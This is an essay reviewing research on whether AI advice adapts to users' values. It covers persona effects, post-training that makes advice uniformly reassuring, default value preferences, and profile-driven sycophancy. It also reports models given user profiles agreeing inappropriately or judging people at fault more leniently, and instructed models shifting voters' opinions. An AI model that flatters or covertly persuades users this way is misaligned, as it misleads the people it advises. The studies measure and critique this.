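A political persona can also exaggerate real differences. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) gave models personas and tested them on whom a self-driving car should spare. The models' choices changed most with a political persona, whereas people's choices varied most with age and gender and hardly at all with politics. Some of the models' preferences even became the opposite of people's. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, but the result is a reason not to use a party label as a substitute for someone's moral values.

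Results from moral questionnaires are also a reason for caution. In Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues' *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (2025), models told to answer as liberals or conservatives matched real liberals more closely than real conservatives. Adding a detailed persona moved the answers further from those of real people. Models from different developers seem about equally susceptible to personas. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 15 models and found that a change of persona affected the most susceptible one only 1.6 times as much as the least. Both studies measured stated moral views, so they can't show whether the models' advice would also change.

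Real information about the user can also change a model's verdict. In Jain, Park and colleagues' *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then took ten Reddit posts about everyday conflicts over subjects such as eating habits, exercise and travel. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in all ten. Five models answered a version of "Was I wrong?" for each post, with and without information from the students' chats.

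Without any information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault in 30% of replies, Claude Sonnet 4 in 36% and GPT-4.1 Mini in 73%. A short memory profile drawn from a student's chats raised these shares by 45, 33 and 16 percentage points. The full chats had smaller effects, of 12, 2 and 4 points. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the chats. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues suggest may have mattered more than the information in it.

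These verdicts changed a great deal, mostly becoming more lenient, and the students' gender and politics made no significant difference. The profiles contained whatever the chats had revealed, and nobody had measured the students' values. A student who cares most about tradition and one who cares most about independence might therefore both be told that they had done nothing wrong. The advice would look highly personalised compared with replies given without a profile, even though it was the same for both students.

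## Why does advice stay generic?

Advice may stay generic for at least four reasons. Training can give a model one way of advising that it uses with everyone. A model can favour certain values by default, whoever is asking. It can detect a difference between two people or situations without changing its advice. And sometimes the same advice is right for everyone. More than one of these reasons can apply at once. Trained refusals to name a party and overlong value profiles explain some other cases, but advice also stays generic without them.

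The first explanation has the most evidence, but most of it is about how the advice sounds rather than which option the model recommends.

### One way of advising for everyone

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which it learns from sample replies and from judgments about which of its own replies are better. Post-training seems to teach models a reassuring manner that they use in almost every situation.

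*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model replies to 1,280 Reddit posts about problems such as debt, depression, infidelity and family quarrels. The human reply was the top-rated comment on each post. A model judge scored how soothing or challenging each reply was, and how much it helped the person face the facts and make their own decision. The two scores together place each reply in one of five styles of advice.

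| Manner of advising | What the reply does | Human replies | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | Supports the person and helps them think about their choices | 46.2% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 91.3% |
| Challenging | Tells them something hard to hear and offers a way forward | 7.6% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Practical | Gives neutral, procedural help | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
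| Placating | Comforts them without engaging with the facts or their choices | 20.2% | 0.2% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Harsh | Criticises them without offering a way forward | 20.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

People changed their tone depending on the subject. On posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, 93% of human replies were not reassuring, compared with 26% for Gemini, the most varied of the three models. For GPT-5.1, the share was at most 1.1% in each of the 14 contexts.

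The size of the gap depends on the judge. With two other model judges, the models' reassuring share was between 55% and 92%, and the human share was only about 14%. The models reassured far more than people did with all three judges, but they were almost completely uniform only with the first.

The human replies are not a standard of good advice either, and some of the variety that the models lack is undesirable. The first judge labeled 41% of the human replies placating or harsh. On 64 posts in a related collection where the writer might have been at risk, a model judge rated 19% of the human replies as potentially harmful, compared with 3% of the replies from OLMo-3-7B, a small open model.

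OLMo's makers released a version from each stage, so we can also see when the reassuring manner appears during training. Kumar and colleagues gave these versions 1,652 situations. The table shows the share of replies that each judge rated as reassuring.

| Version of OLMo-3-7B | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 26.9% | 4.4% | 5.5% |
| After training on sample replies | 70.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% |
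| After training on preferences between replies | 78.2% | 43.0% | 46.4% |
| Final version | 74.0% | 37.2% | 40.3% |

All three judges found a sharp rise in the share of reassuring replies, but replies became less varied in manner only by GPT-5.4-nano's labels. The other two judges labeled most of the earliest version's replies as placating, so by their labels post-training replaced a good deal of empty comfort with something better. The earliest version also received its prompts in a different format, which may account for part of the change.

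### From a slight preference to a fixed habit

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the mathematics by which a slight preference can become a near-universal default. A common form of post-training rewards replies that people or judges rate highly, and penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Suppose reassuring replies earn slightly more reward than challenging ones. At the best balance between reward and penalty:

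odds of reassurance after training = odds before training × e^(β × Δ)

Here Δ is the extra reward for reassurance, and a higher β means a weaker penalty. Suppose reassurance and challenge start out equally likely and Δ is 0.1. Reassurance then becomes 2.7 times as likely as challenge when β is 10, and 148 times as likely when β is 50, although the raters' preference is equally strong in both cases.

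A default like this would matter little if users could easily override it. Dierking and colleagues tested this using everyday decisions between two actions, each expressing one side of a cultural difference such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to choose one side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family when neither topic had appeared in training.

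The researchers then told the models to answer according to a stated value, even if it conflicted with what they would otherwise recommend. At the start of training, the models could usually follow either side. They became less able to follow the side opposite their training as it continued, and by the end Llama-3.1 could hardly ever follow both sides on the same question. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, but further training weakened this ability too.

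This experiment is the clearest evidence that a default can turn into resistance to a user's values. However, the researchers deliberately trained each copy on one side of one disagreement, while commercial developers train for many aims at once. Released models keep at least some ability to act on other values, since in a forced choice they usually pick the action that fits a value assigned to them.

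More training doesn't always make a model harder to steer. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), a study of steering models toward honesty, reports that a steering score for OLMo-3 fell by 83% over the training stages that produce the ordinary chat version. In the version trained to reason, the score rose overall. The effects were small and concerned only honesty, but they suggest that the kind of training matters as well as the amount.

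Advice given in the same manner may also differ in what it recommends. A model could warmly encourage Ana to leave her job and just as warmly encourage Ben to stay. Kumar and colleagues compared different situations but never gave the same situation to users with different values, so their results better explain why so much advice sounds alike than why two users would get the same recommendation.

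### Favourite values

A model could also vary its tone but keep recommending whatever serves the same few values. *Growth First, Care Second?* tested models for such preferences using 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit forums, on careers, friendship, and advice from women and from men. In one dilemma, someone has to choose between moving to a city and staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, in this case fulfilment and stability. The researchers grouped the resulting 2,288 values into four broad ones, which were growth, security, achievement and connection with others. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose an option in each dilemma.

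For each pair of broad values, the researchers calculated how often a model chose the option reflecting one value over the option reflecting the other. A value's score is its average win rate against the other three. In an invented example, if a model chose growth over security 55% of the time, over achievement 50% of the time and over connection 66% of the time, growth's score would be 57%.

Connection had the lowest score in all three models. Growth scored significantly higher than connection and security, but not significantly higher than achievement. The results varied somewhat by subject, with security winning more often and growth less often in the women's forum than in the careers forum. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so the pattern doesn't come from picking whichever option is listed first.

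It is less certain that this comes from a preference for growth. People often write to Reddit about friendships and relationships that already make them unhappy, so the option labelled "connection" may mean staying in them. A sensible adviser with no favourite values might also reject that option. The same doubt applies to the near-identical choices that models make in other everyday dilemmas. The study also assigned only one value to each option, although someone might move to a city for money, friends and freedom.

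Models that give vague replies can still share a default answer. In a small informal test in May 2026, one person asked ten configurations of seven leading models which jobs are best for a person to take, "morally speaking". They usually gave no concrete advice. When the tester added that people disagree and told the models to pick an answer using their best judgment, seven of the ten configurations put reducing catastrophic risks from AI at or near the top of their lists.

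The models needed no such push when asked where they would donate money, and eight of the ten put global health first. Many of their answers drew on effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of time or money.

The test scored only one answer per question from each configuration, and later attempts showed that the wording mattered. The tester's mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, asked three free chatbots a similar question about money in her own words, and their answers leaned less toward effective altruism. Someone else, who had taken a son to hospital, asked Gemini how to help other parents and got an answer with nothing resembling effective altruism. The models' default may therefore depend partly on questions that leave out everything personal.

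A default preference makes advice generic only if it outweighs the values a user has stated. These tests can't show whether it does, because none of the users told the models what they valued. Better evidence comes from value profiles, where the model received users' values and those who put power first still got some of the worst-matched advice.

### Noticing a difference without acting on it

*Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compares advice from four inexpensive models with the top-rated comments on 11,565 Reddit posts about relationships. In one post, a woman describes a husband who monitors her phone and times her trips to the grocery store. The top comment calls this controlling and tells her to plan her exit. GPT-4.1-nano's response suggests an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

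To check whether the models had missed the harm in such posts, van Nuenen had them sort the posts by topic in a separate task. All four models placed 891 of the posts in a harm-related category. He scored the advice using lists of words and phrases about leaving or staying. On these 891 posts, the human comments scored 0.64 for leaving and the models scored 0.39. The models scored 0.28 on posts where none of them had seen any harm, so harm affected their advice only slightly.

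Van Nuenen also reports a larger gap on 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments used language that favoured leaving. Selecting posts by their comments guarantees a high human score, however, so the 891 posts are a fairer test. Reddit is also an unusual standard for comparison, as he acknowledges, because its users vote for blunt and confident comments. An adviser who has read only one side of a story may have good reason to be more hesitant about telling a stranger to end a marriage.

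When van Nuenen told the models to reply as a commenter on the forum would, the gap between models and humans in how often they recommended leaving shrank by 38%. GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging, but DeepSeek became as blunt as the humans, so a prompt could change at least DeepSeek's caution. The models as a group, however, became even more likely to offer sympathy instead of telling people that they were free to act.

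Kumar and colleagues looked for the same gap inside OLMo. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it had written a word. The probe tried to predict whether reassuring, challenging or practical advice suited the post. The researchers took the correct label from the human reply, but replaced placating with reassuring and harsh with challenging.

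The probe identified the right manner 65.4% of the time, with the three manners weighted equally, but OLMo's own replies used the right manner only 30.8% of the time. The difference was greatest for posts that called for a challenge, where the probe identified 75% of cases and OLMo challenged the person in 5%.

A second probe, trained on the numbers that represent the words of the prompt before the model has processed them, already reached 59.9%. Much of the information is in the vocabulary of the post, and a probe can use it even if the model never does. The probe results are therefore not enough to conclude that OLMo had identified what to do but left it out of its advice.

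OLMo also struggles to challenge people partly because it lacks the skill. Given six attempts at each of 77 situations that called for a challenge, it produced at least one constructive challenge in 7.9% of them. Guidance drawn from the human reply raised this to about 22%. Even with that guidance and 64 attempts at each situation, it succeeded in fewer than half.

### Why activation steering was not enough

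Activation steering might bring out the right manner if it is already present in the model's internal state. Kumar and colleagues first steered OLMo away from sycophancy, but this did little to make it more willing to disagree. On posts that called for a challenge, the share of replies that gave one rose only from 16% to 20%. They then steered the model with a direction computed from examples of constructive challenge. This raised the share to 39%, while unnecessary challenges rose from 1% to 5%.

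The second result is more encouraging, but the examples included replies from models that the researchers had already retrained, so it doesn't show that the original OLMo contained everything it needed. In another test, they took a model that had learned to imitate human replies and steered it away from harshness and toward constructive challenge. The model gave no more constructive challenges than before, and the judged quality of its advice fell.

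Advice probably stays generic in part because this kind of steering adds the same direction whoever is asking. It can make a model more likely to challenge people in general, but the model still has to work out who needs a challenge and what to tell them.

Dierking and colleagues found a different kind of failure in their one-sided models. They showed a model a question, two answers and a value, and asked which answer expressed that value. When a model could no longer follow a value, it usually couldn't identify the matching answer either. In a small share of these failures, the model identified the matching answer but still chose the other one.

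The two findings are compatible because a probe can find information in a model's internal state that the model fails to use when asked a direct question. The tasks also differed, since OLMo had to infer from a post what sort of reply would help, while Dierking's models received an explicit value and had to match an action to it.

The second task is closer to what Ana needs. It is easy to see that valuing independence favors leaving a secure job, so if a model still recommends staying, its default or its assessment of the facts has probably outweighed her values. In a family quarrel, where the same value can support either option, the model may fail to work out what the value implies.

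### When the same advice is right

Some advice should not depend on the user's values. The woman whose husband times her shopping needs the same information about her safety whether she cares most about tradition or independence. Someone with chest pain should call an ambulance even if they love taking risks. But uniform advice can still be bad. If van Nuenen's commenters are right about the husband, the models gave many people the same inadequate suggestion.

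In other cases the facts allow more than one choice, but the values aren't opposed. Two leading models screened the 200 everyday dilemmas for *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. At least one model flagged some tension in 195 of them, but both classified only 39 as conflicts between opposing values like Ana's and Ben's.

Values probably matter in more than those 39, since two values can favour different options without being opposites. Still, if a researcher gave randomly chosen dilemmas to users with opposite values and the recommendation stayed the same in half of the pairs, that could mean either that the steering failed or that the advice was good.

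A test could tell the two apart by using two sets of questions. The first would contain dilemmas where the advice should depend on the user's values. These could be chosen as in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment in which people wrote advice for others. It used a language model to shortlist 30 real posts in which each of four broad groups of values supported a different action. The second set would contain questions that facts or safety settle. Before the test, human advisers who had read each user's values would confirm which questions belong in which set.

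| Where values should decide | Where facts or safety decide | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation changes | Recommendation stays the same | The model follows values where it should |
| Recommendation stays the same | Recommendation stays the same | The model fails to follow values |
| Recommendation changes | Recommendation changes | The model follows the user too far |

The prompt should require a recommendation, as in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments, so that vague replies aren't confused with identical ones. A second run without that requirement would show how often the model avoids choosing in ordinary use.

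When a model gives Ana and Ben the same recommendation on a question from the first set, follow-up questions can narrow down the cause. The researcher can first ask which option Ana's values favour. If the model answers incorrectly, it can't connect her values with the action. If it answers correctly, the researcher can tell it to decide by those values alone. If the model then tells Ana to leave, it can follow her values but gave them too little weight before. If the shared recommendation favours the same value across many dilemmas, the likely cause is a default preference.

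Changing the facts gradually would be an even more sensitive test. Suppose a model tells both Ana and Ben to stay when they have two months of savings. The researcher could raise the savings month by month and note when the advice changes. If the model tells Ana to leave once she has four months but doesn't tell Ben to until he has twelve, their values affect the advice, even though a test at two months would have missed the effect. If the advice changes at six months for both, their values made no difference.

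### Attempts at repair

The obvious way to make a model's manner less uniform is to train it on human advice. Kumar and colleagues trained three versions of OLMo this way, using 6,610 situations. One was trained on the human replies alone, one on a short plan before each reply, and one on a reconstructed line of reasoning before each reply. All three became about as varied as people.

They also picked up people's faults. Where the human reply had offered a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the imitations were harsh instead. The researchers then asked 178 Americans with experience of giving advice to rank replies without knowing their source. Each imitation beat the original OLMo in only about a quarter of the rankings, both for what the person seeking advice would want to hear now and for what would help them in the longer run.

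These raters rejected the imitations as a whole, so the study can't show how much the choice of manner mattered apart from the wording or content. The training also damaged the model more generally, and the version trained on replies alone scored 18 percentage points lower on a test of school mathematics.

The researchers compared 13 training methods in all. The most successful taught the manner first and the quality second:

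1. OLMo wrote six replies to each situation, three of them with the help of notes reconstructed from the human reply.
2. A model judge found the reply closest in manner to the human one, and OLMo trained on 1,825 of these. It therefore learned from its own writing and took only the manner from people.
3. OLMo wrote new replies, and the judge scored their tone, understanding of the situation, honesty, potential harm and wordiness without seeing the human reply. Further training made high-scoring replies more likely.

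The table gives the averages from two model judges.

| | Original OLMo | Imitating people | Manner only | Manner, then quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manner fits the situation | 23.6% | 11.1% to 16.0% | 32.6% | 40.7% |
| Challenges when needed | 13.5% | 52.6% to 55.5% | 39.5% | 51.0% |
| Challenges when not needed | 2.0% | 11.5% to 14.5% | 4.5% | 6.4% |

In one post, a man takes food away from his wife when he thinks it is too fatty, because fatty meals have made her feel ill since an operation. The original OLMo called his concern "commendable". The retrained model told him he was overstepping and should support her "without using control as a tool". The researchers chose this example to illustrate the change, so it is clearer than most.

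In a second study, 159 people compared the original model with three of the retrained ones. They ranked the model trained on manner and then quality above the original 56.3% of the time for expected longer-term help, and 49.5% of the time for what the person would want right now. They also rated its advice as more likely to do harm, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, although the model judges had predicted less harm. The human ratings deserve more weight because one of those judges had also supplied the model's training feedback. Nobody followed up real advice seekers, so both the benefit and the harm are predictions.

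Misplaced confidence is one possible source of harm. A version trained on manner alone mentioned "the recent loss" to a parent whose son had recently overdosed, though nobody had died. The notes used in training sometimes went beyond what the post contained, and the researchers suspect the model learned to do the same.

This training taught OLMo to respond to situations, and nobody has tested whether it also became better at following a user's values. Dierking and colleagues worked more directly on that ability. They took the versions of Llama-3.1 that could no longer follow both sides and trained them only to identify which answer matches which value. After a few updates, the models could follow both sides on over 90% of new questions, and they largely kept their default when nobody specified a value. The training questions closely resembled the steering prompts, which may explain part of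 the success. Even so, the result suggests that a developer can give a model a cautious default and still have it follow users who want something else.

Dierking and colleagues also propose changing the default itself. The developer sets a target for how often each outlook should appear, and training balances that target against the reward:

new share ∝ (share under ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

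The symbol ∝ means the results are then scaled to add up to 100%, and α sets how much the target counts. If ordinary training would make a model advise caution 99% of the time, the target is 50%, and α is 0.5, the cautious share falls to about 91%. In an early trial, a small Llama model's answers moved closer to the target while the reward still rose.

Such a target could keep a model from pushing everyone toward the same choice when they haven't told it what they value. But it wouldn't make the advice personal, because a model could meet a 50/50 target by telling a random half of its users to leave their jobs. Ana and Ben would then get different advice about half the time, and in half of those cases the model would tell Ana to stay and Ben to leave.

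## What happens to users when advice does follow their values?

Advice that follows Ana's values could help her choose the life she wants. It could also flatter her, hide useful options from her or make her easier to influence. Experiments with personalised chatbots support some of these worries more than others. Most of these experiments gave the model a mix of personal details instead of a value profile, and they don't show whether users made better decisions afterwards.

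### The case for following a user's values

Trading a steady income for freedom is right for some people and not others. Ana will have to live with the result, so her priorities should count for more than the adviser's.

As with voting advice, a chatbot's leanings reach far more people than one human adviser's. *Deflecting the Value Compass* cites audits in which the values of commercial models resembled those of people in rich, Western, educated, industrialised democracies. If so, advice given without knowledge of the user's values rests on values that many users don't share, so it isn't neutral. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) mention personalisation as one proposed way to serve people with different values.

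The argument has limits. A user who puts power first, for example, has no special claim to advice on humiliating a colleague.

Akbulut and colleagues point to research in which recommender systems and targeted advertising shaped people's preferences instead of adapting to them. Researchers also worry that such systems confine people to views they already hold, or steer them toward choices that don't serve their long-term well-being. A chatbot that knows its users' values might do the same, and might also tell them what they want to hear.

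### Serving a value or agreeing with a view

Suppose Ana has decided to leave her firm, and a client offers her a two-year contract. It pays a fixed monthly fee, but the client sets her hours, approves her methods and forbids her to work for anyone else. She could instead take on several smaller clients. She tells the model she is going to sign because independence matters most to her and she will finally be her own boss.

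A model that agrees with her view congratulates her. Advice that serves her values keeps independence as the goal and differs from her view only on how to reach it. The model points out that she would still have a boss, and recommends the smaller clients if she can handle the uncertainty.

The two kinds of advice don't always differ:

| What the user values most | What the user plans to do | Advice that serves the value | Advice that agrees with the view |
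|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Sign the contract | Take smaller clients | Sign |
| Independence | Take smaller clients | Take smaller clients | Take smaller clients |
| Security | Sign the contract | Sign | Sign |
| Security | Take smaller clients | Sign | Take smaller clients |

When a user's plan already fits their values, both kinds of model give the same recommendation, so a researcher has to vary the value and the plan separately. If the advice changes when only the plan changes, the model is at least partly agreeing with the user. A small change can be justified, since Ana may know something about the client that she hasn't mentioned.

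*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar distinction into its measure of sycophancy. Agreement counts as a fault only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. A model judge first labels each claim in the user's message, for example as valid, refuted, contested or a matter of values. It then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Under this measure, a model may accept that independence matters most to Ana, but it should challenge her belief that the contract would make her independent. The judge matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples.

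### Does knowing the user make a model more agreeable?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to elicit inappropriate agreement with a particular fictional user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, so personal details alone didn't cause the increase.

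Because the messages were designed to provoke agreement, the 7 points don't measure how often an ordinary user would be misled. The user's attitude seemed to matter more than the profile. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. So Ana may get a more honest answer by asking what is wrong with her plan.

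Jain and colleagues found that profiles drawn from real chats also made several models more lenient toward people who had behaved badly. But some models became more lenient after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the leniency therefore can't come from following the user's outlook. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a small decrease of 1.5 points after a long run of science, mathematics and coding questions, so the type of conversation probably matters.

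Jain and colleagues also asked students to rate how closely explanations of government policies reflected their own politics. Using the students' past chats brought the explanations closer to their views only when the model had correctly inferred those views, and then by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. A model that infers a user's views more accurately can therefore also slant its explanations more accurately toward them.

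This evidence is a good reason to test any model that receives profiles, but it doesn't show that profiles always lead to flattery, since Claude 4.6 Opus hardly changed. A low score doesn't prove that a model gives good personal advice, because a model that ignored the profile would also get one.

### Training a model to be supportive

Flattery can also come from values that developers train into the model. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate version of each of eight open models for each of 15 values, including honesty, creativity, privacy and humour. These values were traits for the model to show in its writing, not the priorities of a particular user. When the prompt also named the value, the models' language became more empathetic and validating for all 15 values. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

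Arora and colleagues conclude that the training made models more sycophantic, but their test measured human-like language, including expressions of empathy and validation. A model could tell Ana that her wish to be her own boss makes sense and still advise her not to sign. Every value had this effect, perhaps because the training examples all came from the same pool of replies, in which empathy was by far the most common of the 15 values. Training another version on a random sample from the pool would show how much of the effect came from the values themselves.

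Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured inappropriate agreement directly. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage it, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model with a judge that rewarded either the value or its opposite. On average, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies when the judge rewarded the value, 36.9% when it rewarded the opposite, and 37.9% when it was given no special value. Supportiveness produced the largest gap, 6.0 points.

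Some of this was almost inevitable, because the judges were told that, for social harmony, they should favour replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The experiment therefore shows what happens when a developer defines a value like social harmony carelessly, not that kindness itself leads to flattery. A developer could just as well define supportiveness as helping people reach their goals, including by correcting them.

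Among 20 values picked at random, rewarding self-expression or awareness of the user's context increased inappropriate agreement, while rewarding realistic expectations or intellectual objectivity reduced it. A developer who wants advice to fit the user could therefore also reward honesty about likely outcomes.

Users don't always prefer to hear that they are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of people's choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one in all three, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The collections differed most on moral and interpersonal claims that the study's judge considered wrong. On these claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while participants in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five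 countries to study diverse values, favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. A model trained only on the Chatbot Arena choices would probably give more flattering advice.

### Needless mentions and missing options

A user's profile can affect a reply even when the user hasn't expressed an opinion. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models user profiles with ten attributes, including age, profession, income, preferences, and physical and mental health. The models often brought these details into answers where they were unnecessary. They also turned factual answers into unrequested personal guidance, which the researchers call "advice inflation".

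On a scale where 100 means no needless personal references, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3 when given a profile, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0. Profiles also lowered accuracy on standard test questions by up to 4.3%. One simple remedy was to have the model first consider whether it needed the personal information. When Haiku had both a profile and past conversations, this raised its score from 15.6 to 91.0, so much of the problem seems avoidable.

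Missing options are harder to notice and to fix. Wang and colleagues asked 13 models for advice on 100 open questions on behalf of 50 fictional people. For each question, they gathered about 20 suggestions from all the models' replies and marked which ones would be useful to each person. On average across models, replies included 81% of the useful suggestions when the model had no profile of the person and 43% when it had one. The missing suggestions varied with attributes such as gender, age and physical health. Ana, for example, might hear about leaving or staying but never about going part-time.

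The size of this effect is uncertain. In a separate analysis of 800 responses in the same paper, the loss from a profile was only about 5.5 percentage points. A shorter list can also be better advice, since recommending one course of action means leaving others out. But users can't reject an option if the model leaves it out. Having the model reflect first helped little here, raising GPT-5.4-mini's share from 39% to 45%. A developer could instead have the model list the options before it sees the profile, then use the profile only to rank them.

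In another test, Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in the user's profile, and 94.8% of the replies switched sides. That would be an almost perfect score on the pair measure used for Ana and Ben. Wang and colleagues treat the switching as a fault because they chose questions that a model could answer without knowing the user.

Profiles like these also contain information that many people would rather keep private. A value profile can contain much less of it. Ana can tell a model that independence matters most to her without revealing her age, income or health. Values can still be sensitive, because others may be able to guess a person's religion or politics from them. A system that stores values should at least let users see and delete what it has recorded, as Akbulut and colleagues recommend for personal information in general.

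### Five days of personalised relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested how personalisation affects people over five days. They recruited participants online, and 992 completed the study. Each had a 15- to 20-minute conversation with a chatbot every day, on a set topic such as personal boundaries or how they show appreciation.

Before the study, all participants filled in a long survey about their personality, life events, hobbies and circumstances. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group's chatbot received a summary of the survey, another's received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third group's had no information about the user.

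| What the researchers measured | Change over the five days | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Rose in all groups | None detected |
| How competent and useful it seemed | Rose in all groups | None detected |
| Willingness to act on its advice | Rose in all groups | Lower at first with either kind |
| Personal details in users' messages | Rose in all groups | Rose faster with conversation summaries |
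| Regret about sharing information | Measured only at the end | None detected |

Both groups with a personalised chatbot rated it as clearly more personalised than the third group rated theirs, but they didn't find it more useful, appropriate or creepy. These results give little support to the idea that personal details make advice much more helpful, or that they quickly create a strong attachment.

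The lower willingness to act on the advice is surprising. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that users may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. However, the group with conversation summaries showed the same reluctance on the first day, when there were no earlier conversations to summarise. The instruction to personalise, which both chatbots had received, is therefore a more likely cause than the personal information. By the fifth day, the survey group's initial gap in willingness had shrunk by roughly half.

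Personalisation also didn't make people accept impossible suggestions more often in a test of over-reliance. The group with conversation summaries accepted plausible suggestions slightly more often, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Compared with the group without personalisation, those whose chatbot had used the survey were more comfortable asking experts, and perhaps also friends. Akbulut and colleagues think that a chatbot that uses a survey feels more like a machine, and so replaces human advisers less easily than one that remembers earlier conversations. The study did not test this explanation.

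Every group talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of thinking about relationships for five days or answering the same questions repeatedly. The survey summary also covered far more than values, and the researchers did not measure whether the advice followed users' values. In earlier work that Akbulut and colleagues cite, Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off for it, so users' willingness to follow advice is a poor measure of how good it is.

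### Can a conversation change the values it should follow?

A model can follow a user's values only if the user has some. *Deflecting the Value Compass* tested whether a conversation with a chatbot can change people's values. Two hundred American adults wrote advice for people facing three different dilemmas and filled in part of the Schwartz values questionnaire after each. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values.

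The conversations nevertheless moved people's priorities toward personal concerns and away from social ones. The three groups moved by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point questionnaire scale, compared with those who only read the text. Most of the change came from achievement and power becoming more important to people, while concern for others hardly fell. By the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference had almost disappeared.

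It isn't clear what in the conversations caused this. The chatbot users spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the readers, which may have contributed. The models' usual values are not an obvious explanation, since GPT-4o tended to leave achievement and power out of its own advice in the study by Rakshit and colleagues. In this experiment, the researchers did not score which option people recommended, so it is unknown whether the change in priorities changed anyone's advice.

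Even a brief change in Ana's priorities could matter if she resigns straight after the conversation. A system that infers her values from her chats might also record a priority that the chat produced. Asking about her values before the conversation, and again on another day, would reduce both risks. How much people liked or trusted the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities moved, so Ana couldn't rely on her impression of it as a warning.

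### Who is steering the model?

A company could use Ana's profile to sell her something instead of helping her. If it knew she loves independence, it could present the restrictive contract as a path to freedom. Evidence on this kind of tailoring is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues describe one study in which messages were more persuasive when matched to people's personalities or politics, and another in which personal details added little compared with the choice of model, its training and the style of argument.

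The instructions given to a model seem to matter more. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had American voters discuss a policy issue with a model. On average, the voters' opinions moved 3.5 percentage points toward the position the researchers had measured for that model. But models told to argue for one side moved opinions by over 10 points more than models left to discuss the issue naturally, which had no detectable effect. The estimate for natural discussion was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

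People who followed the news closely or knew language models well were no harder to persuade. Voters were harder to persuade when the model argued against their own party, so existing loyalties offer some protection. For Ana, the result suggests that a hidden instruction to promote the contract would be more dangerous than information about her values alone. But a model with both could make the sales pitch sound like personal advice.

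### DeliberationBench as a standard for influence

Good advice also changes minds, so a standard that forbids all influence would forbid useful advice. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing a model's influence with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a representative group of citizens give their opinions on several policies. They then read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, before giving their opinions again.

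This standard is attractive because people can accept the process as fair without agreeing on which opinions should win. Suppose support for a voting reform rises after a poll and support for a tax falls. If conversations with a model also raise support for the reform and lower support for the tax, that is some evidence that the model informs people instead of manipulating them.

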